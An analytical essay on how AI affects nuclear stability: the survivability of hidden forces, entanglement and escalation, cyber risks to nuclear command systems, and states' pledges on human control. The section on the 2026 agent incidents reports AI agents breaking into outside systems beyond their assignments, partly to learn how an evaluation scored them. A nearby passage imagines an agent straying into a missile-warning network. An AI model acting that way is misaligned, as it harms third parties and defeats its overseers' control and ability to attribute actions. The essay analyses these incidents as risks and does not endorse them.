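Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was making nuclear forces harder to hide and protect. They recommended that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. In his 2023 paper, Press called gains in computer processing perhaps the most important change in remote sensing. Drones and ground sensors, some of which operate continuously, now add to the data satellites collect, and AI helps sort it.

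Press also objects that sceptics often show the limits of one new sensor and conclude that hiding is safe. To hunt its opponent's submarines during the Cold War, the United States spent years learning their routes, timing and radio habits. It also placed sensors at points they had to pass and practised following them. Press's criticism is fair for studies such as MacDonald's and Li's, which examined space radar. A country that also had spies, drones and intercepted messages would not have to search its opponent's whole territory.

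His most worrying evidence also comes from the Cold War. In some periods, he writes, the United States was trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed it was. A state's safest weapons can therefore become vulnerable without its knowledge. However, the successful tracking of Soviet submarines does not show that today's American ones are vulnerable. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for including American submarines in their argument.

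Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND report, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI can also improve concealment and deception, so better detection need not make hidden forces visible. Some participants in RAND's workshops had made a similar point. If engineers can guess how a rival's software recognises a launcher, they can look for a paint scheme, a cover or a false radio signal that makes the software fail.

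Press replies that machine learning is good at finding subtle patterns in noise, and that more data will make it harder to fool. He adds that even sceptics accept that operators of nuclear forces will become less confident that those forces can survive. This last point could be true even if Geist is right about whether a search for those forces would succeed.

Geist's side has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether a disarming strike could succeed, at least for the major powers. An attacker can collect years of peacetime data, but it gets only one attempt, against deceptions it may never have seen. Fetter and Sankaran think an attacker could learn to recognise these deceptions during a long conventional war, but probably not in the days before a nuclear one.

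Recent assessments mostly agree. Glaser's *The end of MAD?* (2025) introduced a set of journal articles, including those by Stefanick and by Fetter and Sankaran. He wrote that together they suggest American prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining". In its 2025 study, SIPRI also expected large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure, but thought smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, might become more vulnerable.

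### A hundred launchers

A hypothetical example shows how effective an attacker would have to be. A state has 100 mobile launchers, and its rival finds and destroys each one with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, an average of 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*^100.

| Assumption | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
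| 90% success against each launcher, independent | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% success, independent | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% success, independent | 0.1 | 90% |
| 90% success on average, with shared errors | 10 | 33% |
| 99% success against whatever is attacked, with 100 perfect decoys and enough weapons for 100 targets | About 50 | Practically zero |

A 90 per cent success rate would be excellent in a conventional war, but in a nuclear first strike against 100 launchers it would leave ten on average. Even if missile defences stopped half of the missiles from those ten, the other half would get through.

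The fourth row drops the assumption of independence. Suppose the tracking software has a 90 per cent chance of working as intended, in which case the attacker destroys 99 per cent of the launchers. In the other 10 per cent of cases, the defender has found a disguise that fools the software everywhere, and the attacker destroys only 9 per cent. On average, ten launchers still survive, but the attacker now has a one-in-three chance of destroying them all and a one-in-ten chance of facing about 91. Tracking every launcher with the same program makes an attack more of a gamble, which could attract a desperate leader and deter a cautious one.

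Decoys protect launchers by using up the attacker's weapons. In the last row, the attacker cannot tell 100 launchers from 100 decoys and can attack only half of the 200 targets, so about half of the launchers escape attack, however accurate its missiles are.

The attacker also has to know its own success rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at least 99 per cent, it would need about 300 complete trials without a failure. It can test detection and tracking by following a rival's launchers in peacetime, but it cannot rehearse the strike itself against a real opponent that is trying to hide. If a leader thinks that success rates of 90 and 99 per cent are equally likely, the chance of complete success falls to about 18 per cent. Even after the attack, a burnt-out vehicle in a satellite picture might be a decoy, and the leader would have to decide what to do next without knowing how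 many launchers were left.

The two sides can draw different conclusions from the same number. At 99 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives, which should be enough to deter almost any attacker. But the defender still has a 37 per cent chance of losing its whole force, a risk few governments would accept.

### What frightened states do

The defender also has to guess what the attacker can do, because a state that can track its rival's weapons has good reason to hide the fact. Horowitz and colleagues thought that automation was more likely to be seen as improving counterforce than to actually improve it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018), for example, found that some Chinese strategists fear a disarming American strike. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, reports that Russian analysts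 are alarmed by commercial radar satellites, which they see as undermining Russia's traditional reliance on camouflage and deception. Either fear can change what a government builds and how it plans to use it, though neither proves that the weapons are exposed.

One response is to build more weapons. SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional forces is probably one reason for China's build-up. In the example, with a 90 per cent success rate, doubling the force to 200 launchers would raise the average number of surviving launchers from 10 to 20 if the attacker bought enough weapons to attack them all. If it could still attack only 100, about 110 would survive. The type of weapon also matters. CSIS argues that China's new silos leave it more exposed to a disarming strike than its number of warheads suggests. Press recommends a mixture of hardened and mobile weapons, because an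 attacker would then have to solve several problems at once. He believes such a force can deter without launch on warning or a major expansion.

Dispersal is cheaper, but its timing can be dangerous. Launchers are harder to hit once they leave their garrisons, as are submarines once they leave port, and their departure can warn a rival to back off. But Fetter and Sankaran point out that better surveillance would reveal the preparations. A rival that believed war was close might attack before the weapons got away, so a state that relies on dispersal has a reason to disperse early, when it is least certain that it needs to.

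Some responses change who can order a launch, and when. A government that fears losing contact with scattered launchers can delegate launch authority to their commanders, but one of them might then launch by mistake. China might also reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons first if foreign navies put more pressure on its submarines, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018). If it did, those navies could respond by hunting the submarines harder.

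Launch on warning relies more on NC3 than any other response does, and it may become harder to use safely. Fetter and Sankaran compared an ordinary Russian warhead with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies lower and so stays below the radar's horizon for longer. After radar confirmed an attack on American silos, a president would have about 14 minutes to decide if the attack used ordinary warheads, and two if it used glide vehicles. Russia would need hundreds of glide vehicles to threaten most of the silos. If it built them, Fetter and Sankaran suggest, the United States might accept two infrared detections instead of requiring radar confirmation, one of the launch and one of the vehicle's hot glide through the atmosphere. That would give the president more time, but both detections would come from infrared sensors on satellites, so they would be more likely to share an error than detections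 from a satellite and a radar.

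## Could AI-enabled conventional or cyber operations trigger nuclear escalation?

A conventional war can unintentionally damage an opponent's nuclear command system when nuclear and conventional missions share sensors, satellites, networks or weapons, a condition called entanglement. Acton (2018) argued in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that a state might attack a satellite or radar to win a conventional war, and that the victim might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. This danger exists without AI, but AI may increase it because software can speed up conventional attacks and AI agents can now break into computer networks.

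The United States acknowledges that its satellites and radars for detecting nuclear attack also alert its defences against conventional missiles. Russia's warning radars also track objects in space. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) adds that cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with less redundancy, so losing any part of it now matters more.

### One satellite, two capitals

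Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war. Chinese missiles keep failing to hit American air bases because infrared satellites alert the missile defences, so China disables one of the satellites. The table shows how the crisis could then unfold, using reactions that Acton, Li and Zhao consider plausible in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (2018).

| Event | What the side that acts wants | What the other side may conclude |
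|---|---|---|
| China disables an American warning satellite | To get conventional missiles past the defences | China is blinding the United States before a nuclear attack |
| The United States strikes anti-satellite weapons deep inside China | To protect its remaining satellites | American strikes on China's nuclear forces may come next |
| China disperses its mobile nuclear missiles | To help them survive | China is preparing to launch |
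| The United States threatens a nuclear response | To deter a Chinese launch | The United States is about to strike first |

Each government could regard all of its own steps as defensive. Acton calls the American error in the first row "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which Washington may fear that waiting will mean losing the satellites it needs to find and destroy Chinese missiles. He thinks such an attack on China's forces would almost certainly fail, but leaders may not know this and may not want to give up the option.

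The loss of the satellite is more alarming the less Washington would expect China to attack it in a purely conventional war. Suppose American officials see a 1 per cent chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike, and think it would attack the satellite in 90 per cent of such cases. If they would also expect the attack in 30 per cent of purely conventional wars, then by Bayes's rule the attack should raise their estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike to about 3 per cent. If they see no conventional reason for the attack and would expect it in only 1 per cent of such wars, their estimate should rise to about 48 per cent.

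This is a good reason for the easiest remedy that Acton and colleagues propose, teaching leaders about entanglement before a crisis. They write that few people in China or Russia regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, so leaders there may be quicker to assume the worst.

Entanglement can also encourage restraint. Acton and colleagues suggest that China may not want to separate its nuclear and conventional forces, because mixing them helps deter American attacks on the conventional ones. This deterrent works only if American commanders know which targets serve both forces and have time to consider the consequences.

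### Faster than anyone can consult

In the war with Iran, American forces reportedly struck 2,000 targets in four days, or about one every three minutes, whereas that many had previously taken months. Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, cites the figure as evidence of how much AI tools such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System speed up operations.

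Iran has no nuclear weapons, so these strikes could not provoke Iranian nuclear retaliation. In a war with China or Russia, officers would have to check whether each radar, relay station or launcher also served nuclear forces. If each check took half an hour, about ten officers would have to work around the clock to keep up. If 100 of the 2,000 targets had a nuclear role and the officers identified 98, the attackers would still hit the other two.

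Software could help with these checks by comparing every proposed target with a list of protected sites, and unlike human staff, it does not tire during a long operation. But an attacker can list only the nuclear links it knows about, and its opponent keeps many of them secret.

An underwater drone may lose contact with its commanders while following a submarine, so its programming has to determine whether it keeps following. Acton and colleagues expect states to use such drones more aggressively than crewed vessels because no crew is at risk. The country being tracked may be unable to tell whether the drones are targeting its attack submarines or the ones that carry its nuclear missiles.

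Faster weapons can also create new shared targets. If the United States deployed conventional hypersonic gliders, Russia would probably track them with its early-warning satellites, because warning radars detect gliders late if at all. Acton points out that this would give the United States a conventional military reason to attack satellites that may previously have had only a nuclear role.

Commanders sometimes need speed because of earlier decisions about where to put their forces. NATO keeps few troops in the Baltic states and plans to reinforce them quickly if Russia attacks. Acton thinks this plan would probably lead the United States to strike command systems deep inside Russia to gain time. A larger force in the region would reduce the need for speed, though Russia would find it provocative.

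### Stopping missiles before launch

A "left of launch" operation stops a missile before it leaves the ground, for example by sabotaging its components, hacking its control system or bombing its launcher. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* quotes the American argument that such operations would give leaders more ways to defeat a missile and reduce the burden on interceptors.

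The best-known cyber operation against a nuclear-armed state's missiles, the reported American effort against North Korea, may never have worked. Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) says that President George W. Bush asked American agencies to infiltrate North Korea's missile supply chain, and that some reports attributed a failed test in 2012 to American hackers. CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* notes that cyberattacks were also believed to have caused North Korean failures in 2017, but finds no concrete evidence that they did.

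A bluff could be dangerous too, because it may undermine North Korea's confidence that its missiles will work. If North Korea wanted ten missiles to reach their targets and expected sabotage to stop half, it might plan to fire twenty. It might also plan to fire earlier, before the attacker could disable more.

Good Authority's *The U.S. wants to stop North Korean missiles before they launch* explains that successful sabotage creates a different problem, because cyber operations rely on deception, which conflicts with the clear communication that nuclear deterrence requires. If the United States had secretly disabled North Korea's missiles, it would have good reason to stand firm in a crisis. North Korea, unaware of the sabotage, might stand firm as well. The United States could not correct North Korea's mistake without revealing the flaw, which North Korea would then repair.

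AI could help attackers find flaws in missile software and recognise launchers preparing to fire, but it might not reveal what a missile carries. An American strike on a Chinese DF-26 about to be fired at an air base, for example, would also destroy part of China's nuclear-capable force. The Washington Times (2025) counts Israel's strikes on Iranian missiles that year as left-of-launch operations, meaning attacks on missiles before they are fired, but those strikes are weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would respond.

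### Shared and commercial satellites

Shabbir uses the term "hybrid NC3" for nuclear command systems that include satellites and other equipment with civilian uses. Most of her examples belong to governments. American missile-warning satellites also detect wildfires and volcanoes, and the navigation systems GPS, BeiDou and GLONASS serve both civilians and nuclear forces. An attack on any of them would affect far more than a nuclear command system.

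Evidence that private companies' satellites carry nuclear orders is much weaker. Space Systems Command's *Forging the Future* describes a March 2026 event where the US Space Force's NC3 director spoke to industry about strategic satellite communications. The event shows that the military wants companies' help, but this could just mean buying satellites from them. SatNews (2026) reports that US Space Command invited commercial partners to classified war games about nuclear weapons in orbit, because an explosion there would damage their satellites too.

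Large commercial constellations could make communications more resilient in a conventional war because an enemy would have to disable many satellites. But a report cited by SpaceNews estimates that a high-altitude nuclear blast would cause most unhardened satellites in low orbit to fail within weeks to months. Some might still relay messages in the first hours, but a government could not count on them in a long nuclear war.

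Using commercial satellites for nuclear communications would also make it harder for an attacker to know what it was hitting. If a company's satellite carried both battlefield video and a nuclear command link, an enemy might disable it because of the video without knowing about the link. In *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector*, Ayala Arboleda concludes that private companies are neither inherently stabilising nor destabilising, and calls for better governance and more transparency. Governments have reason to resist more transparency, because a public list of satellites with nuclear roles would also help an enemy choose targets.

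Even the United States has difficulty finding out what a satellite carries. In war games in May 2025, former American officials concluded that US tools were too weak to confirm a suspected nuclear device in orbit, and they saw a high risk of premature escalation, according to Military Times' *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (2026).

### Espionage that looks like an attack

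A state can see a missile strike on its radar, but if it finds hostile software in its nuclear network, it may not know who put it there or what it is for. Both spies and attackers need access to the network, whether to read its data or corrupt it. Acton (2020) explains in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that analysts may need more time to identify the software's purpose than leaders have to make a decision. Even if analysts establish that it can only copy files, the intruder might use the same entry point to install something more harmful.

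An intruder may also have a defensive motive. Each side in a crisis wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch, and the other's nuclear networks are a good place to find out. But the same information could help the intruder destroy the victim's forces, so the victim has reason to worry even if it correctly identifies the intrusion as espionage.

The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had entered its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

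Malicious software can also spread further than its makers intended. AI agents add to this risk because they choose many of their own steps. For example, a commander might order an agent to map the computer network used to supply an enemy's air bases. If the agent found a password that also opened a missile-warning network, it might enter that network too, especially if it had been told to map everything it could. The victim would see this as a deliberate intrusion into its nuclear systems.

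### The agent incidents of 2026

AI agents have already accessed real outside systems without authorisation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations with faulty settings, according to Anadolu Agency. In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its assignment in 29 per cent of runs, The Next Web reported in September.

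None of this is evidence that an AI agent has gained access to NC3 or could do so. Hugging Face runs a service on the public internet, while Acton judges that nuclear networks are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere.

The incidents raise concerns about control and attribution. The agents were working on hacking tasks, as a military cyber agent would be, and went beyond the limits their developers had set. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. In a nuclear crisis, a government could therefore honestly deny an intrusion by its own agent, and its rival would have little reason to believe the denial.

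### How well can nuclear networks withstand attack?

Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* emphasises that getting into NC3 remotely and controlling it in secret would be extremely hard. Acton doubts that any cyberattack could permanently disable a state's nuclear command. At best, an attack would work as a "pause button", because the state probably has several separate systems and could eventually find analogue or even non-electronic ways to launch.

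Isolation helps, but Acton warns that it is not a complete solution. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these can connect networks that are otherwise separate. A state may also be unaware of some connections. Air Force Times' *Cyber innovation and partnerships are key to future deterrence* (2022) reports that a cyber team studying the American missile complex at Malmstrom Air Force Base found critical communications dependencies that nobody had documented.

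Older equipment gives modern malware less to infect, but it also wears out. Admiral Cecil Haney, a former head of STRATCOM quoted by Dunnmon, said the ageing NC3 system still worked but the risk to its mission was increasing.

Redundancy protects sensors better than it protects the centres that process their data. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that an attacker would struggle to blind a modern network of many different sensors, because each type requires its own method of attack. AI can also help operators keep an accurate picture when some sensors fail. But the data from all the sensors flow into a few processing centres, which makes those centres more attractive targets. Schneider worries most about an attacker who alters the data there. Even a small change could make operators distrust everything on their screens, particularly if they don't understand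 how the software reached its conclusions.

AI could help defenders as well as attackers. Defense Daily's *NRO, NGA Create Cybersecurity Framework For Commercial Partners* reports Senator Elissa Slotkin's call for the Pentagon to use Anthropic's Mythos model to find gaps in its security. Defenders have a large advantage because they can examine their own code openly and repair it in peacetime, whereas attackers have to work in secret. The timing of a discovery also matters for stability, because analysts could take months to study a rival's spying software if a defensive program found it in peacetime, but leaders might have to guess its purpose within hours if it were found during a war.

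The record so far is reassuring. Schneider reviews studies of past cyber operations, war games and surveys, and reports that cyberattacks have not generally made crises more violent. People also tend to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when hacking might be the cause. But none of the real cases involved a major nuclear power that was losing its warning satellites in a war and then found an intruder in its command network.

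Fear of hacking could also make nuclear forces less safe, even if no intrusion occurs. Acton suggests that a state might remove the electronic locks on its weapons to prevent an enemy from using them to block a genuine order, or might delegate launch authority to more junior officers. Either step would make an unauthorised launch more likely.

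## What have states said and agreed about human control?

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and India) have said publicly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such pledge. The five pledges are political commitments rather than treaty obligations, and the narrowest cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. When the UN General Assembly demanded human control over NC3 as a whole in December 2025, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution and the other three abstained.

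| State | Public position and date | What it covers | Force | UN vote, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review and working paper with the UK and France, 2022; joint statement with China, November 2024 | 2022: all actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision. 2024: the decision to use nuclear weapons | National policy and political statements; the defence authorisation act for 2025 adds a limit in domestic law | Against |
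| United Kingdom | Working paper with the US and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Political statement | Against |
| France | Working paper with the US and the UK, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Political statement | Against |
| China | Joint statement with the US, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | Abstained |
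| India | Statement at the UN, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | Abstained |
| Russia | Statement at the UN, October 2025 | No pledge; says "human control" has no agreed definition | None | Against |
| Pakistan | Did not mention the AI text in its UN speech of 30 October 2025 | – | – | Abstained |
| Israel | Did not mention the AI text in its UN speech of 30 October 2025 | – | – | Against |
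| North Korea | Did not mention the AI text in its UN speech of 30 October 2025 | – | – | Against |

The United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the nine states that voted against the resolution, six of them nuclear-armed. RSIS (2026) reports that all nuclear weapons states either opposed it or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

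The table lists no policy for Pakistan, Israel or North Korea because they did not comment on the resolution. All three spoke in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, the day before the committee held the first vote on it. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), they discussed other nuclear resolutions but did not mention this one. Speakers had five minutes and many texts to cover, so the omission reveals little about how these states control their weapons.

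India's position has become slightly broader. In November 2025 its delegate said that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans", which describes what India itself would do. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India, told the First Committee that such decisions "should be taken by humans", which could apply to every nuclear-armed state. He also said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", but did not say how India would answer them. The words that News India Times (2026) quotes from his speech are mild, although it presented the speech as a sharp warning.

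### What each promise would allow

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise by nuclear-armed states in a 2022 working paper to the UN on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states. Shanahan quotes its pledge to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and notes that the paper does not mention AI. The paper describes the pledge as consistent with long-standing policy, so the three governments were not claiming to accept a new limit.

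The meaning of "critical" matters a great deal because the government that runs a system also judges which of its actions are critical. "Involvement" is also imprecise. An officer who approves a computer's report without examining it is involved in informing the President but has little control over what the President is told.

The 2024 promise by the United States and China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN resolution applies to NC3 systems, whatever they contribute to that decision. The table applies the three wordings to four hypothetical programs. Its answers are interpretations, and a government could dispute several of them.

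| Hypothetical program | US–China statement, 2024 | US–UK–French paper, 2022 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches missiles by itself when sensors report an attack | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tells the President that an attack has begun, with no officer checking the report | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reroutes messages around a damaged link without asking anyone | Allowed | Depends on whether the government considers rerouting critical | Depends on whether rules that people set in advance count as control and oversight |
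| Summarises intelligence outside NC3 for a presidential briefing, with nobody checking the summary | Allowed | Forbidden if the summary is critical to the decision | Probably allowed, because the program is not part of NC3 |

The 2022 paper and the UN resolution therefore overlap, but neither covers everything the other does. The paper covers whatever informs a decision about using nuclear weapons, including an analyst's chatbot. The resolution covers nuclear command, control and communications equipment, including routine communications software. It may not cover a tool in an intelligence agency, such as the one that led to the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo.

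The US defence authorisation act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, but its examples protect the transmission of the President's orders to the weapons better than the flow of information from sensors to the President. Congress would have to pass another law to remove the provision, whereas an administration can replace a nuclear posture review by itself. But the act gives China and Russia no right to inspect American systems or to complain about a breach.

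Officials serving under President Trump have described the human role in more general terms than the 2022 review. Shanahan quotes General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, as telling the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". This wording makes people responsible but doesn't specify which steps they must carry out or check themselves.

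The United States once tried to spread the broad formula beyond its two nuclear-armed allies. The State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of good practices for governments to endorse. According to Shanahan, its original draft included human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons or NC3, and Shanahan gives no reason for the deletion. The broad formula remains a commitment by three allies.

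### Biden and Xi, 2024

President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their statement is much narrower than the 2022 paper, but it is an agreement between rivals, each of which has more reason to fear the other's automation than that of most other states.

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned that such systems could deepen strategic miscalculation and upset the global strategic balance (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). The 2024 sentence does little to address these risks, since software can cause a miscalculation even if a person still makes the decision.

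The two leaders did not set up any means of checking compliance, which would be hard anyway because an outsider cannot see whether a launch order came from a person. The statement does set a public standard, so if one side later announced an automated launch system, the other could point out that it had broken its commitment. Shanahan welcomed the agreement but wrote in September 2025 that it remained to be seen whether current or future administrations would follow through.

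### Trump and Xi, 2026

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to War on the Rocks, US officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

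The summit ended on 25 September with an agreement on a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both governments' accounts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would happen by November 2026. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would happen in November. Both governments said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

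The two governments' accounts differ more noticeably in what they call the technology than in their dates. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI ("super intelligence"), according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. If both governments meant the same technology, the difference has no practical effect. However, if one side later argued that the term covers only the most advanced systems, the rule-based software and image classifiers in a warning system would fall outside the incident channel.

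The two leaders also spoke about AI differently. Xi called for both countries to ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control". Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. The Chinese readout of the meeting includes the principle of human control, which War on the Rocks sees as an echo of the 2024 statement. The resemblance is weak because the readout's principle applies to all AI, while the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The broader principle gives nuclear planners no specific guidance, and a government could satisfy it by regulating companies without changing its own warning software.

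The incident channel's value for nuclear stability is also unclear. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly discussed civilian cases. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected notifications when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. But his colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command and control.

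That would require someone to recognise the incident first. Triolo said both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other country, and probably dedicated technical staff. OpenAI's delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents shows why the domestic rules come first. A government cannot warn a rival about an intrusion that nobody has traced. Military systems are a harder case because neither side will readily describe a failure in its own NC3.

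Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought these limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. War on the Rocks similarly notes that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either side's AI development. It treats the dialogue as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

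It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had said in a speech that Washington had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". He said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel. He also expected them to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", language close to Xi's. His remarks confirm that the plan was still in place in November, but not that the two delegations had met.

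### The General Assembly's demand

Most governments have no nuclear weapons, and they had little part in this debate until 2025. Mexico led an effort to change that. It began consultations on a resolution in July 2025 and submitted the draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN library's entry for *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). None of the six has nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

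The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), opens with the dangers its sponsors saw. AI could distort the conditions in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time they have to respond. It could also malfunction, produce false or misleading outputs, or be vulnerable to intrusion. Any of these could contribute to an accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The preamble also takes note of the US–China statement and of the French and British policy on informing and executing decisions.

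The first of the four operative paragraphs demands that, until all nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, including those with AI. The second urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice. The policies should say that NC3 systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use, and the states should voluntarily tell relevant forums how they implement the policies. The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and the fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

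The resolution's first paragraph covers the systems as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons, but accounts of the resolution tend to make it sound narrower. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, writes that it calls on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans exercise ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. Australia, which voted in favour, likewise said that the resolution sent a signal about human control of the decision.

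The resolution's second paragraph asks "nuclear-weapon States" to publish a policy, but it does not specify whether the term has the same meaning as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where it covers only the five recognised states. If it does, the request does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, although the demand in the first paragraph applies to all nine nuclear-armed states.

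General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, so the word "demands" carries strong political pressure but creates no legal duty. Mexico also stressed that the text set up no new process and would cost nothing. These concessions did not win over any nuclear-armed state. Egypt complained afterwards that the sponsors had given up much of the text's ambition on disarmament to seek common ground, and that the nuclear-weapon states still had not supported it.

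### Why states that endorse human control voted no

On the same day, the Assembly passed a more general resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The nuclear resolution got 49 fewer votes in favor, so many governments that were willing to discuss military AI at the UN hesitated, for several reasons, when the subject was NC3.

#### The terms have no agreed meaning

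Russia told the First Committee that the resolution was premature because states share no definition of AI or of human control. It argued that any commitment made without one would be speculative and open to many interpretations. India also cited concepts that lacked a common understanding, as recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

Russia's objection about definitions has merit. Chinese and American writers use "NC3" to mean different things, and experts disagree about whether rule-based software counts as AI, so a demand for control over "systems that integrate artificial intelligence" could cover nearly everything or very little. But a government does not need to define AI to promise that a person will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the promise rules out leaving the decision to any kind of machine. India has made that promise,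 although it shares Russia's concern about definitions. The objection therefore explains Russia's vote against the resolution better than it explains why Russia has not made a pledge.

#### The subject belongs elsewhere

Russia also objected to discussing nuclear AI separately from broader strategic stability, and said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion. The second position is reasonable, since only those states can describe or change their own systems. In broader talks, a concession on AI might also be easier to trade for something else, such as limits on missile defences or precision weapons, which Russia fears more than nuclear AI.

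Other states also have a claim to be heard, because an accidental nuclear war would affect countries beyond those fighting it. Australia accepted this argument and supported the resolution, but it also called the role of nuclear-armed states vital and encouraged Mexico to keep talking to them. Russia prefers a smaller forum, but that forum's lack of progress weakens its case.

#### The text is too negative about AI

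India said that AI could improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, though it praised Mexico for engaging with states that had other views. The resolution mentions AI's benefits in one paragraph of its preamble, mainly for verifying disarmament rather than for making warnings more accurate.

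Australia and Switzerland had similar reservations but voted in favour. Switzerland thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and wanted more on what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. It abstained on a preambular paragraph about malfunction and intrusion, which in its view mixed up ordinary digital risks with those specific to AI and could overstate how directly an AI error might cause a nuclear incident. Since both governments still supported the resolution, complaints about balance were probably not enough by themselves to decide a vote.

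#### American resistance to UN rules on AI

The United States opposed both resolutions, though Klare reports that it had supported an earlier version of the general one. Only North Korea and Russia voted against that version when the First Committee approved it in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The US delegation voted against the 2025 version, saying that it risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

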